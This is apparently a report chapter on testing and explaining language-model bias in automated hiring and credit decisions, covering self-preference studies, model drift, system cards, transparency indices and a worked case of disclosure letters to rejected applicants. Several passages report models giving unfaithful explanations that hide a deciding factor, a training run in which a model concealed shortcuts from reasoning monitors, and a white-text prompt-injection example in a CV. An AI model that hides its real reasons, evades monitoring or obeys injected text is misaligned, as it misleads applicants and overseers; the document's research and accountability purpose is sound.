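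Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use and had each model rewrite the opening summary. Each model then compared its summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

Bias here is the difference between how often the model chose each version. After adjustment for features of the text such as length, tone and vocabulary, the bias in the larger models ranged from 67 to 82 per cent. GPT-4o had the 82 per cent bias, which means it would choose its own version about 91 times in 100. Most models also favoured their own writing when they had only polished the human summary.

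Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. In the main test, the models received only the two summaries, without a job description, so the effect might be smaller when they read a whole application for a particular post.

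The bias was weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own summary with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's. With human judgements of quality as the standard, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. An employer could reasonably warn that its model may favour AI-written summaries over human ones, but it would need to run its own test before saying which AI tool gives applicants an advantage.

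The employer can also change how biased the results are. An instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé reduced the bias from 79 to 30 per cent in a Llama model, but only from 82 to 61 per cent in GPT-4o. Having two small models with little bias vote alongside GPT-4o reduced the bias to 30 per cent. A developer's measurement of the model alone would substantially overstate the bias for an employer that used either method.

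### Information in the system prompt

Neumann and colleagues found that putting the user's identity in the system prompt instead of a user message increased bias by amounts that varied widely between models. For each demographic group, they measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that the model gave to different users. Moving the user's identity into the system prompt widened this gap by 0.335 on their sentiment score in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made practically no difference in GPT-4o mini. The effect was generally larger in the bigger models.

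They also had the models rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios, including loans, disaster relief and medical care. In one organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the same four patients but swapped the second and third when a statement that the user was Black moved from the user's message to the system prompt.

These models were from 2024, so the figures do not describe current products. But a vendor that tests its product without any customer instructions could miss a similar effect from the instructions an employer later adds.

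### How long a measurement stays valid

Allouah and colleagues repeated their shopping experiment about seven weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a significantly stronger preference for the top row. The shop, the instructions and the model's name had not changed.

An announced update had a larger effect. Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while the researchers were working on their paper. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official version favoured the top. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one washing machine brand's share fell by more than 25 percentage points. A retailer that had described the agent's preferences a month earlier would have listed the wrong best-sellers.

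Age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a measurement is still valid. Results for two models changed little over seven weeks, but an update overturned another model's results in a day. A company should repeat its tests whenever the model version, any layer of the system prompt, the answer format or the task changes. It should also test at regular intervals, in case the developer has changed the model without renaming it. Some developers offer dated versions of their models, which make unannounced changes less likely, but only until the developer retires them.

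It is harder to judge whether a model's preferences stay the same across languages. GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly in all seven languages that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but the outcomes were general, so this does not establish that a model will treat a Spanish CV like an English one. If the logistics company recruits in both languages, it should test the model in both.

### What a company can document now

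A company can document how often a specific version of a product, with specific prompts, favours one option over another in a given task. The logistics company could report how often changing an applicant's name alters their result, or how often shuffling the CVs changes the top ten. The report should include the number of trials and the margin of error. Otherwise, an employer might conclude that there is no gap when the test was too small to find one.

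Developers can give vendors useful warnings about tendencies that recur across many models and settings. For example, Xu and colleagues found that eight of the nine models they tested preferred their own writing to a person's. A vendor that received such a warning would know what to test, even though the developer could not say how strong the effect would be in the vendor's product.

Nobody can yet support a general statement about a model's values. For example, the claim that GPT-4o values people of all nationalities equally was true on one rating scale and false on another. Claims that a model is biased or unbiased in all uses are unsupported for the same reason.

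The evidence therefore supports rules that require disclosure of measured performance in a stated use, as Article 13 of the EU AI Act does, more than rules that require a complete list of a model's preferences. It also supports giving part of the testing to whoever writes the model's final instructions. In recruitment, that will often be the employer, which can rerun the test after each change without knowing how the developer trained the model.

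## Whether one output can be traced to a preference

An employer that has measured its model's tendencies still has to answer a rejected applicant who asks what decided her case. Legislators who require reasons for decisions assume that someone can find this out. The employer could ask the model for its reasons, change a fact in the CV and run the model again, or have a specialist examine the model's internal calculations.

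### Asking the model

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by predicting one piece of text after another. If it has already rejected the applicant, it predicts what a justification for that rejection would look like. The result usually sounds sensible because the training data contain many such justifications, but nothing forces it to match the calculations that produced the rejection. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning should be a more accurate explanation because it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out something that mattered.

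*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the answers where the decision changed. A refused applicant would have received a specific, plausible reason about her debts and had no cause to doubt it.

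Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of written reasoning in 2025, using multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an employer cannot treat detail as a sign that an explanation is accurate.

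Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and one of its successors, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But a keyword search found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Final answers are shorter, which may explain some of the gap, but an employer whose product shows only the final answer sees the less informative part.

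Models explain their answers more faithfully when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and counting how often they justified the same answer to both. The rate reached 13 per cent in one production model but was only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This method catches only explanations that lead to a contradiction, so it would miss a model that marked down every applicant with a career break and always gave some other reason.

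Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. A developer that penalised any mention of race in a hiring model's reasoning might likewise remove the mentions without removing the influence of race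 on the model's decisions.

Newer models may not make it easier to trace an output to a preference. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

A model's explanation still has some use, because models often cite the factors that influence them. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded many suspected hidden biases because the models had cited the factors involved. The employer should treat the explanation as a guess to test. If the product originally returned only a score, the employer should also avoid asking for reasons only after a complaint. Khan and colleagues found that asking for reasons can change a model's ratings, so the new explanation may not apply to the original score.

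### Changing one fact and running the case again

Suppose the rejected applicant's CV shows eight months of supervisory experience. The logistics company submits it 50 times, with the same job advertisement, instructions and model version, and the product rejects her 41 times. The company then changes the eight months to 24 and submits the CV another 50 times, and the product rejects her 12 times.

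The rejection rate has fallen from 82 to 24 per cent, a difference of 58 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*),

or about 8 points here. The true difference probably lies between 42 and 74 points, so the output clearly depends on the stated experience.

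The company can use the same counts to estimate how likely it is that experience decided the rejection she received. If the first 50 runs were repeated with the same random choices inside the model but with the longer experience on the CV, between 29 and 38 of the 41 rejections would become acceptances. At least 29 would change because the changed CV produced only 12 rejections, and at most 38 would change because it produced only 38 acceptances. Experience therefore decided 71 to 93 per cent of the rejections, ignoring the margin of error in the counts. The company can tell her that her experience probably made the difference, but it should add that the product accepted her unchanged CV in 9 of 50 runs, so bad luck also played a part.

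The test does not show why the model gives experience so much weight. The job advertisement may require two years of experience, the training data may link long service with competence, or the model may be using experience as a clue to age. Any of these could produce the same 41 and 12. The company can check the first possibility by deleting the requirement from the advertisement and repeating the test, but it cannot trace the other two through the developer's training.

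A rerun can also mislead. If the applicant lacks both the experience and a required licence, correcting either one alone may not change the output, even though both count against her, so the company would have to change them together as well as separately. A change may also convey more than intended. Adding sixteen months to one job, for example, may close a career gap or make the applicant look older. Arcuschin and colleagues used an AI model to screen out altered applications that changed more than the intended fact, but some odd combinations still passed.

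A company that tests 20 irrelevant facts at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about one of them to look important by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues guarded against such false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of factors they tested. For 20 facts, the threshold would be 0.25 per cent.

Fifty runs of each version are also too few to find a small effect, such as a slight racial preference. When the model rejects about half the time, the standard error of the difference in rejection rates is 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 2.5 would take 800 runs of each version.

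The amount of variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which examines hiring bias in anonymised résumés, reports very little variation between repeated runs at a temperature of zero. At that setting, 50 identical submissions might produce 50 identical rejections, and the company would learn little. It should use the product's normal settings, whatever they are, because those produced the decision.

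An employer can do all this through an ordinary API, since it requires only the model's inputs and outputs. The employer needs the original prompt, the CV as submitted and continued access to the same model version. If the product ranks applicants against each other, the employer also needs the other applications.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to connect a model's outputs to its internal calculations. As a model processes a CV, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to recognisable ideas. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a search for a pattern that represents expertise. The researchers derived a pattern specific to hiring from pairs of prompts that had the same job description but CVs of differing relevance. Hiring rates changed when they strengthened or weakened this pattern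 inside the model, so the pattern influences decisions rather than only correlating with them.

The researchers also found that the internal signals affecting hiring differed between demographic groups even where the models' decisions showed no direct difference. An employer that tested only outputs would have missed this. Such a difference harms no applicant unless it affects a decision, which it might do if the employer changes its instructions.

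These results concern hiring rates over many CVs, and explaining one rejection is harder. A researcher could weaken the expertise signal while the model processes the applicant's CV and see whether the rejection disappears. If it did, that would show that the signal mattered in her case, but not which lines of her CV produced it, whether another signal that nobody looked for mattered more, or why training gave the signal its weight. She also can't dispute a list of numbers from inside the model the way she could dispute a date on her CV.

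Most employers could not run such a test, because it requires reading and altering the model's internal numbers, and an API normally returns only the output. The developer could, and so could a vendor that runs a downloadable model and employs the right specialists.

### Matching the method to the legal wording

Under the GDPR, the applicant can ask for the "logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU reads this as a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company can explain the mechanism by describing what data the product received, what instructions it followed and what score led to an interview. A rerun can help explain the result by showing how different data would have changed it, which the CJEU suggested telling people. It also helps with the Vienna court's concern that a company could give false information without anyone being able to tell,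 because a regulator with access to the same model version could repeat the 100 runs.

American credit law is more demanding. It requires lenders to tell a refused borrower the "specific reasons", which must be the principal ones. A lender that reran the case to identify them would have to compare the effects of changing every plausible factor, and the result would depend on how large it made each change. For example, adding $10,000 to an applicant's income may matter more than removing one late payment, while adding $2,000 may matter less. A traditional scorecard avoids this problem because it gives each factor a fixed number of points, so the lender can see where the applicant lost the most.

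A lender that wants to use a language model could keep this advantage by having the model extract facts from the application and using a fixed formula to make the decision. Young describes a similar approach by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into computer code that produces the answer. By design, the steps accurately show how the code produced the answer, but the method does not suit open-ended judgements. The model could still misread an application, but the borrower could spot and correct a wrong income figure. For explaining refused credit, this approach is safer than reconstructing the reasons afterwards.

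Under Colorado's act, the person who reviews a rejection receives the "principal factors" behind it, and no one has to disclose source code or model weights to provide them. Rerun results suit this purpose because they could show the reviewer that experience changed the outcome and a missing certificate did not. The reviewer could then decide whether eight months of experience was too little for the job. The employer could also pass on the model's own explanation, marked as unverified, but would be wise to wait until the reviewer has read the CV. A persuasive explanation makes it easier to defer to the model, which reviewers must not do under the act.

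## What developers' documents contain, compared with what the rules ask

Rerunning an application hundreds of times takes work, so the logistics company might first check what the developer has already published. Suppose the vendor's screening product runs on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model is more than 200 pages long. It also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

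The card has no section on hiring, lending or product recommendations. Its roughly seven pages on bias and integrity cover political even-handedness, elections and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Alignment, which here means whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, gets about 49 pages. Capabilities get 40, and the model's welfare gets 27.

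The welfare chapter has a section on the model's "preferences", which covers the tasks the model tends to choose, the trade-offs it makes about its own treatment and its view of its constitution. A personnel manager who searched the card for "preferences" would find about 12 pages on these subjects but would not learn which applicants the model favours.

Other parts of the card are more useful to an employer than their headings suggest. Anthropic warns that the quality of the model's output varies by language, so a company that recruits in Spanish and English has reason to test both. A page on "self-recognition bias" is a sensible starting point for a vendor worried about the preference for AI-written résumés that Xu and colleagues found. Mythos 5.1 also follows a system prompt that tells it to state a falsehood more often than recent Claude models do, if the falsehood seems fairly harmless,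 so an employer should check what its careers chatbot does when its instructions contain a mistake about applicants' rights.

The card also mentions that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A vendor that uses the API writes its own prompt and may get different results. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but the new card seems to follow the same structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the new card's chapters in the same order and calls the first "the usual model training summary".

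### Other developers' documents

Other developers also write mostly about severe risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control, and abilities that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on training and about 80 on what Google calls frontier safety. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6 Astra system card covers how the model handles requests for help with violent attacks or fraud, and whether it refuses harmless requests.

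A year earlier, developers that tested for safety at all wrote in much the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), safety and frontier-risk tests filled 10 of the 17 pages in Google's card for a Gemini 2.5 model. Another developer's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety tests.

Google also publishes short cards for its everyday models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* has one paragraph on known limitations. The model may invent facts, respond slowly or time out. Its knowledge reaches March 2026 on some subjects but only January 2025 on others, so it might fail to recognise a safety certificate introduced in late 2025. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for further limitations and acceptable uses, so a vendor has to read both.

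Documents for business customers mostly cover practical matters. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* page lists the inputs this small open model accepts, its maximum answer length, the regions where it is available and its release date, and links to the model card. Anthropic's summary table for Claude Opus 4.7 covers acceptable uses, release date, means of access and integration guidance, often by linking to another document. Several of these items match what EU law requires developers to give companies that build on their models. Amazon's "AI Service Cards" and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve a similar purpose for each company's own AI services.

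Vendors can also download two well-known Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and test them directly.

The table compares what deployers might want to know with what they can find out. Where the table mentions customers and regulators, it describes EU law.

| Item | Who can see it | What the documents provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public in outline; type and origin for customers; quantity and selection for regulators | Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private data sets, and data generated by other models |
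| What the model is optimised for | Public as a broad aim; the item in the developer's file is for regulators only | Anthropic aimed post-training at the values in Claude's constitution |
| Intended principles and priorities | Public for some developers | Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec |
| System prompt | Public for some products; regulators receive it from developers that sign the EU code's safety chapter | xAI's prompts for Grok, for example, but not the instructions a vendor adds |
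| Tendencies in hiring, lending or recommendation | No section in the Fable 5.1 card | Anthropic reports tests on politics, elections and stereotypes |
| Known limits | Public | Google DeepMind mentions invented facts and gaps in recent knowledge; Anthropic mentions differences between languages |
| Notice of changes | Public | Release announcements, and change logs in some system cards |
| The model itself | Public for Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Weights that a vendor can download and test |

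A developer could have written a full account of its training choices for the AI Office, or answered a vendor's questions under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing either. The logistics company therefore cannot conclude from an omission in a system card that the developer has broken EU law. But the company cannot use a document it has never seen to answer an applicant.

More of this information may be moving out of public view. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, looked at 13 organisations and found uneven progress in publicly documenting their models' effects. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors".

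### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has tried to measure developers' openness since 2023. CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes a score out of 100, based on 100 indicators. One indicator in the first edition was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data work. The index measures how much a company discloses about its model and business in general, so a company could score well without testing how its model treats job applicants.

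*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the index's first edition gave ten developers an average of 37 points. Six months later, 14 developers averaged about 58. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 13 companies averaged just over 40. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The average could have fallen without individual companies becoming more secretive. The researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 45, so those two account for about 5 points of the 17-point fall. A real decline in disclosure, harder indicators or the other changes in the list of companies could explain the rest.

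Seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Google, submitted reports about their own models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists six for which the researchers had to prepare the report themselves: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. A company knows where its own disclosures are, so some of the difference between IBM and the lowest scorers may reflect willingness to take part. Alibaba and DeepSeek show that a company can release a model's weights without helping outsiders assess how open the company is.

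The 2025 edition found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. Information about use and effects would interest an employer, because if many other customers had ranked CVs with the same model and some had complained about the results, the employer would have good reason to test for the same problems. The scores are already old, since they cover models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and the developers have since released newer ones.

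### Why hiring gets so little space

Developers write most about the risks covered by their legal duties. Google arranged its Argon report around weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU code singles out. Anthropic's card refers readers to a risk framework that the company uses to comply with both the code and California's SB 53. Hiring rules put most duties on vendors and employers, so a developer can often meet its own legal duties without testing its model on CVs.

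A developer also cannot test its model in every product that might use it, but developers already run many tests for particular professions. The Fable 5.1 card includes benchmarks for legal work, office tasks and health care. These benchmarks measure how well the model does a job. A test of which applicants it favours when screening them would be a modest addition.

Concern for their reputation may not push the large companies to disclose much more. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the 2025 index. The index suggests that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose far more, but IBM may have less to lose because its models compete less directly with ChatGPT or Claude.

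Trade secrecy is the most common reason for withholding detail. Anthropic, for example, calls its mix of training data "proprietary". Companies have also argued that some models do not need a full report. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while Google promised fuller reports only "once per model family". One AI governance expert objected that versions adapted for particular tasks can behave very differently from the original model.

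The objection is especially relevant to recruitment. How powerful a model is has little to do with how fairly it treats applicants. A vendor that sorts thousands of CVs has good reason to choose a cheaper model, which could be the kind that gets a shorter document. Google seems to accept part of this argument. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company added information about training data and intended uses to help developers build more robust and responsible products.

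### New versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Google releases new versions even more often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash (last updated on 21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August) and 3.8 Flash (2 September). A vendor that always adopted the newest Flash version might have had to repeat its tests three times in about six weeks.

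The computing cost of those tests would be small. A matched-pair test on 2,200 pairs of CVs needs 4,400 answers. Suppose each one uses 1,500 tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and 500 of output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the whole test would cost

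(6.6 × $8) + (2.2 × $40) ≈ $141.

Writing realistic CVs and checking the results would take more staff time, but the vendor could reuse most of that work for the next version.

Release announcements are a poor substitute for such a test. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 as better at coding, reasoning and vision, up to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor, and clearer in communication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opens with improvements in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and scores on difficult benchmarks. A personnel manager could not learn from either announcement whether the new model would rank last month's applicants in the same order as the old one.

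Some announcements describe changes in behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. It also reports that the model is more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. A job applicant might try this by adding "rank this candidate first" to a CV in white text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 more cautiously reports that the model performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every test of this kind. A vendor that read only the announcement might expect an improvement on every test.

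System cards can change after release too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, according to the card's change log. It clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Vendors that had saved the first version would need the log to know that OpenAI had qualified its results.

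Anthropic changed a safeguard in Fable 5 and revised the model's system card accordingly. The first version of the card described measures that made the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models. According to the original wording, preserved in the Hacker News *System Card* discussion, these measures "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wrote that enforcing the ban through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Two days after release, the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 recorded that the safeguard now passed such requests to an Opus model.

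Such safeguards can affect recruitment. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, many queries about cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models if the safeguards flag them. Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Fable 5.1 that its filters would block some harmless requests. If an employer is hiring a security specialist, a CV that mentions many hacking tools might trigger the filter while a vaguer one does not. Two models would then score applicants for the same job, and the employer would know only if the vendor's product recorded which model scored each CV.

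Developers eventually withdraw old versions of their models. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep that model available until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. Colorado requires employers to keep records of a decision for at least three years, so an employer could still have an applicant's file long after it could no longer rerun her application on the same model.

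Access can also end without warning. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* page says that a US government export-control directive led to the suspension of both models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. An employer that had used Fable 5 to reject an applicant on 11 June could not have rerun the application the next day, and would have had to rely on whatever prompts, scores and test results it had already saved.

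## What a deployer can truthfully disclose: a worked case

Suppose in January 2027 the logistics company is hiring shift supervisors in Denver and Berlin. Both offices use ShiftRank 4.2, an invented screening product that a vendor built on a large developer's language model. ShiftRank compares each CV with the job advertisement and returns a score out of 100. The company normally interviews applicants who score at least 60.

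In Denver, an applicant with eight months of supervisory experience scores 54. A recruiter sees the score, reads her CV for about two minutes and rejects her, noting that the job requires two years. In Berlin, an applicant without a forklift licence scores 51. The Berlin recruiters open only applications that score 60 or more, so nobody reads his. The EU AI Act would still cover the Berlin rejection if the company ran the software from Denver, because the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce also covers deployers based outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

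### What the company knows and what it has to find out

The company's files should contain the product version, the job advertisements, the instructions it entered, the CVs it submitted and the scores it received. The company also knows what its recruiters did, but may not have written that down.

In Denver, the recruiter's role now matters a great deal because of rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 under the state's new act. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the rule that covers her. If an employer reviews a score before or during a decision, the state presumes that the score materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Two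 minutes with a CV is weak evidence of this, so the company should assume that the act applies and send the notice.

Business groups dislike the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that an October draft would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. A reviewer could well do that. But even the recruiter may not know whether she would have rejected the applicant without seeing the 54, and the employer is better placed than the applicant to keep evidence about it.

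The company has to ask the vendor which model ShiftRank runs on, what instructions the vendor's own prompt contains, whether the product adds data from other sources, and what limitations the vendor knows about. The August draft of Colorado's rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would require such a vendor to obtain the model developer's documents, as far as possible, and pass them on. But the developer may have none to give if it never offered its model for such decisions.

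The company can measure how ShiftRank's score changes when one fact in a CV changes. But neither the company nor the vendor can find out exactly how much the score swayed the Denver recruiter, or why training led the model to give a licence or a career break a particular weight.

### A test of 1,000 pairs

The Denver applicant's CV also has an eight-month gap between jobs, so the company tests whether ShiftRank marks applicants down for career breaks. Its staff prepare 1,000 pairs of CVs in English. The two CVs in each pair show the same qualifications and total experience, but only one has a break. ShiftRank scores applicants separately, so the staff submit each CV on its own and compare the two scores. The CV without the break scores higher in 560 pairs and lower in 440.

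If *p* is the share of pairs in which the CV without the break scored higher and *n* is the number of pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) ≈ 0.56 ± 0.03,

or 53 to 59 per cent. If the company repeated the whole test many times with new pairs, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A product that was indifferent to career breaks would favour each version about half the time, and would produce a split this uneven only about once in 6,000 tests. ShiftRank therefore very probably has the preference.

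Many of the score differences behind the 56 per cent figure may be a fraction of a point, so it does not mean that 56 per cent of applicants would lose an interview because of a break. The company should also count the pairs in which only one CV reached 60. Suppose there are 70 such pairs, and the CV without the break passed in 47 and the CV with the break in 23. The break then lowered the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 to 4.0 points. This number is more useful to a regulator because it shows how often the preference could change who gets an interview.

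Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If the staff had written only 100 original CVs and made ten pairs from each, pairs from the same original would tend to give similar results. If the correlation between those results were 0.2, the 1,000 pairs would carry about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the first interval would widen to roughly 51 to 61 per cent.

The company can now state that in January 2027, ShiftRank 4.2 with the Denver instructions tended to score CVs without an eight-month break higher than CVs with one. It cannot extend this to CVs in German, other jobs or much longer breaks. It should stop relying on the result as soon as anyone changes the model, a prompt, the advertisement or the pass mark. No rule sets a time limit if nothing appears to change, but three months would be a cautious choice. A monthly check of 100 pairs would reliably detect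 only large shifts, because its standard error is 5 percentage points.

The company needs to do more than record the result. Women may be more likely than men to have taken time off to care for children, so the preference could support a discrimination claim. The company could replace employment dates with total months of experience before it submits a CV, then run the test again.

### The letter to the Denver applicant

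The company should base each sentence of its letter on what it knows, what the vendor has reported or what it has measured. Where it has no such basis, it should say that it doesn't know. The labels in the right-hand column below are for the company's files. The applicant doesn't need them if the wording makes the basis clear.

| Sentence in the letter | Basis |
|---|---|
| We have decided not to interview you for the shift supervisor job in Denver. | Known |
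| We used an automated product, ShiftRank 4.2, to score applications out of 100, and yours scored 54. | Known |
| A recruiter saw your score, read your CV and made the decision. | Known |
| The recruiter's recorded reason was that the job requires two years of supervisory experience and your CV shows eight months. | Known |
| We gave ShiftRank your CV and your application form. | Known |
| The vendor tells us that ShiftRank added no information about you from other sources. | Reported by the vendor |
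| We scored your CV another 50 times, and it fell below 60, our usual mark for an interview, 41 times. | Measured |
| When we changed your supervisory experience to 24 months, it fell below 60 only 12 times in 50. | Measured |
| In a separate test, ShiftRank gave the higher score to the CV without a career break in 560 of 1,000 otherwise matching pairs. | Measured |
| When we removed the break from your CV, it fell below 60 in 39 of 50 runs, too small a change for us to tell whether the break mattered. | Measured |
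| We do not know how far your score influenced the recruiter. | Unknown |
| You can reply to this email to ask for your data, correct factual mistakes or have another person review the decision. | Known |
| We will confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without using AI. | Known |

The deadlines and the ban on AI assistance in the review come from the adopted rules, according to Staney. An applicant who asks for more information about the product must receive it within 15 days.

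The letter gives her reasons that the act does not guarantee. The August draft of the rules would have required the employer to state the principal reasons "with specificity", and to include her score if it was one of them. The employer would also have had to disclose any inference that contributed to the rejection, such as a guess about an applicant's social class based on address and work history. The Colorado Department of Law revised that draft before adopting it, so the company should check the final wording, but including the reasons and the score is safe either way.

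Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded from the August draft that employers could not use a vendor's product for decisions in Colorado if the vendor cannot supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. The Denver recruiter's note might not be enough on its own, because it explains her decision but not the score.

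The company's lawyers may want to remove the sentence about the 1,000 pairs, because the applicant could use it in a discrimination claim. No law discussed here clearly requires her letter to include that sentence. But if the company tells her that it tests ShiftRank for fairness, leaving out an unfavourable result would mislead her. The company could do the reruns only for applicants who ask why they got their scores, since repeating them for several hundred people would take a lot of work.

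### The letter to the Berlin applicant

In the Berlin case, the company has no recruiter's note to quote. Its best evidence of why this applicant scored too low comes from rerunning the scoring, and it has to admit that no person was involved.

| Sentence in the letter | Basis |
|---|---|
| We have decided not to interview you for the shift supervisor job in Berlin. | Known |
| ShiftRank 4.2, an automated product, scored your application 51 out of 100. | Known |
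| Our recruiters read only applications that score 60 or more, so nobody read yours. | Known |
| We instructed ShiftRank to compare your CV with our advertisement, which asks for a forklift licence and two years of supervisory experience. | Known |
| The vendor tells us that ShiftRank used only your CV, your form and the advertisement. | Reported by the vendor |
| We scored your CV another 50 times, and it fell below 60 in 47 of them. | Measured |
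| When we added a forklift licence, it fell below 60 in 9 of 50 runs, so the missing licence probably decided the result. | Measured |
| We do not know why the underlying language model gives the licence this much weight. | Unknown |
| We do not know whether ShiftRank treats some groups worse when they apply in German, because we have not tested this. | Unknown |
| You can give us your view, contest the decision and have a recruiter read your application from the beginning. | Known |
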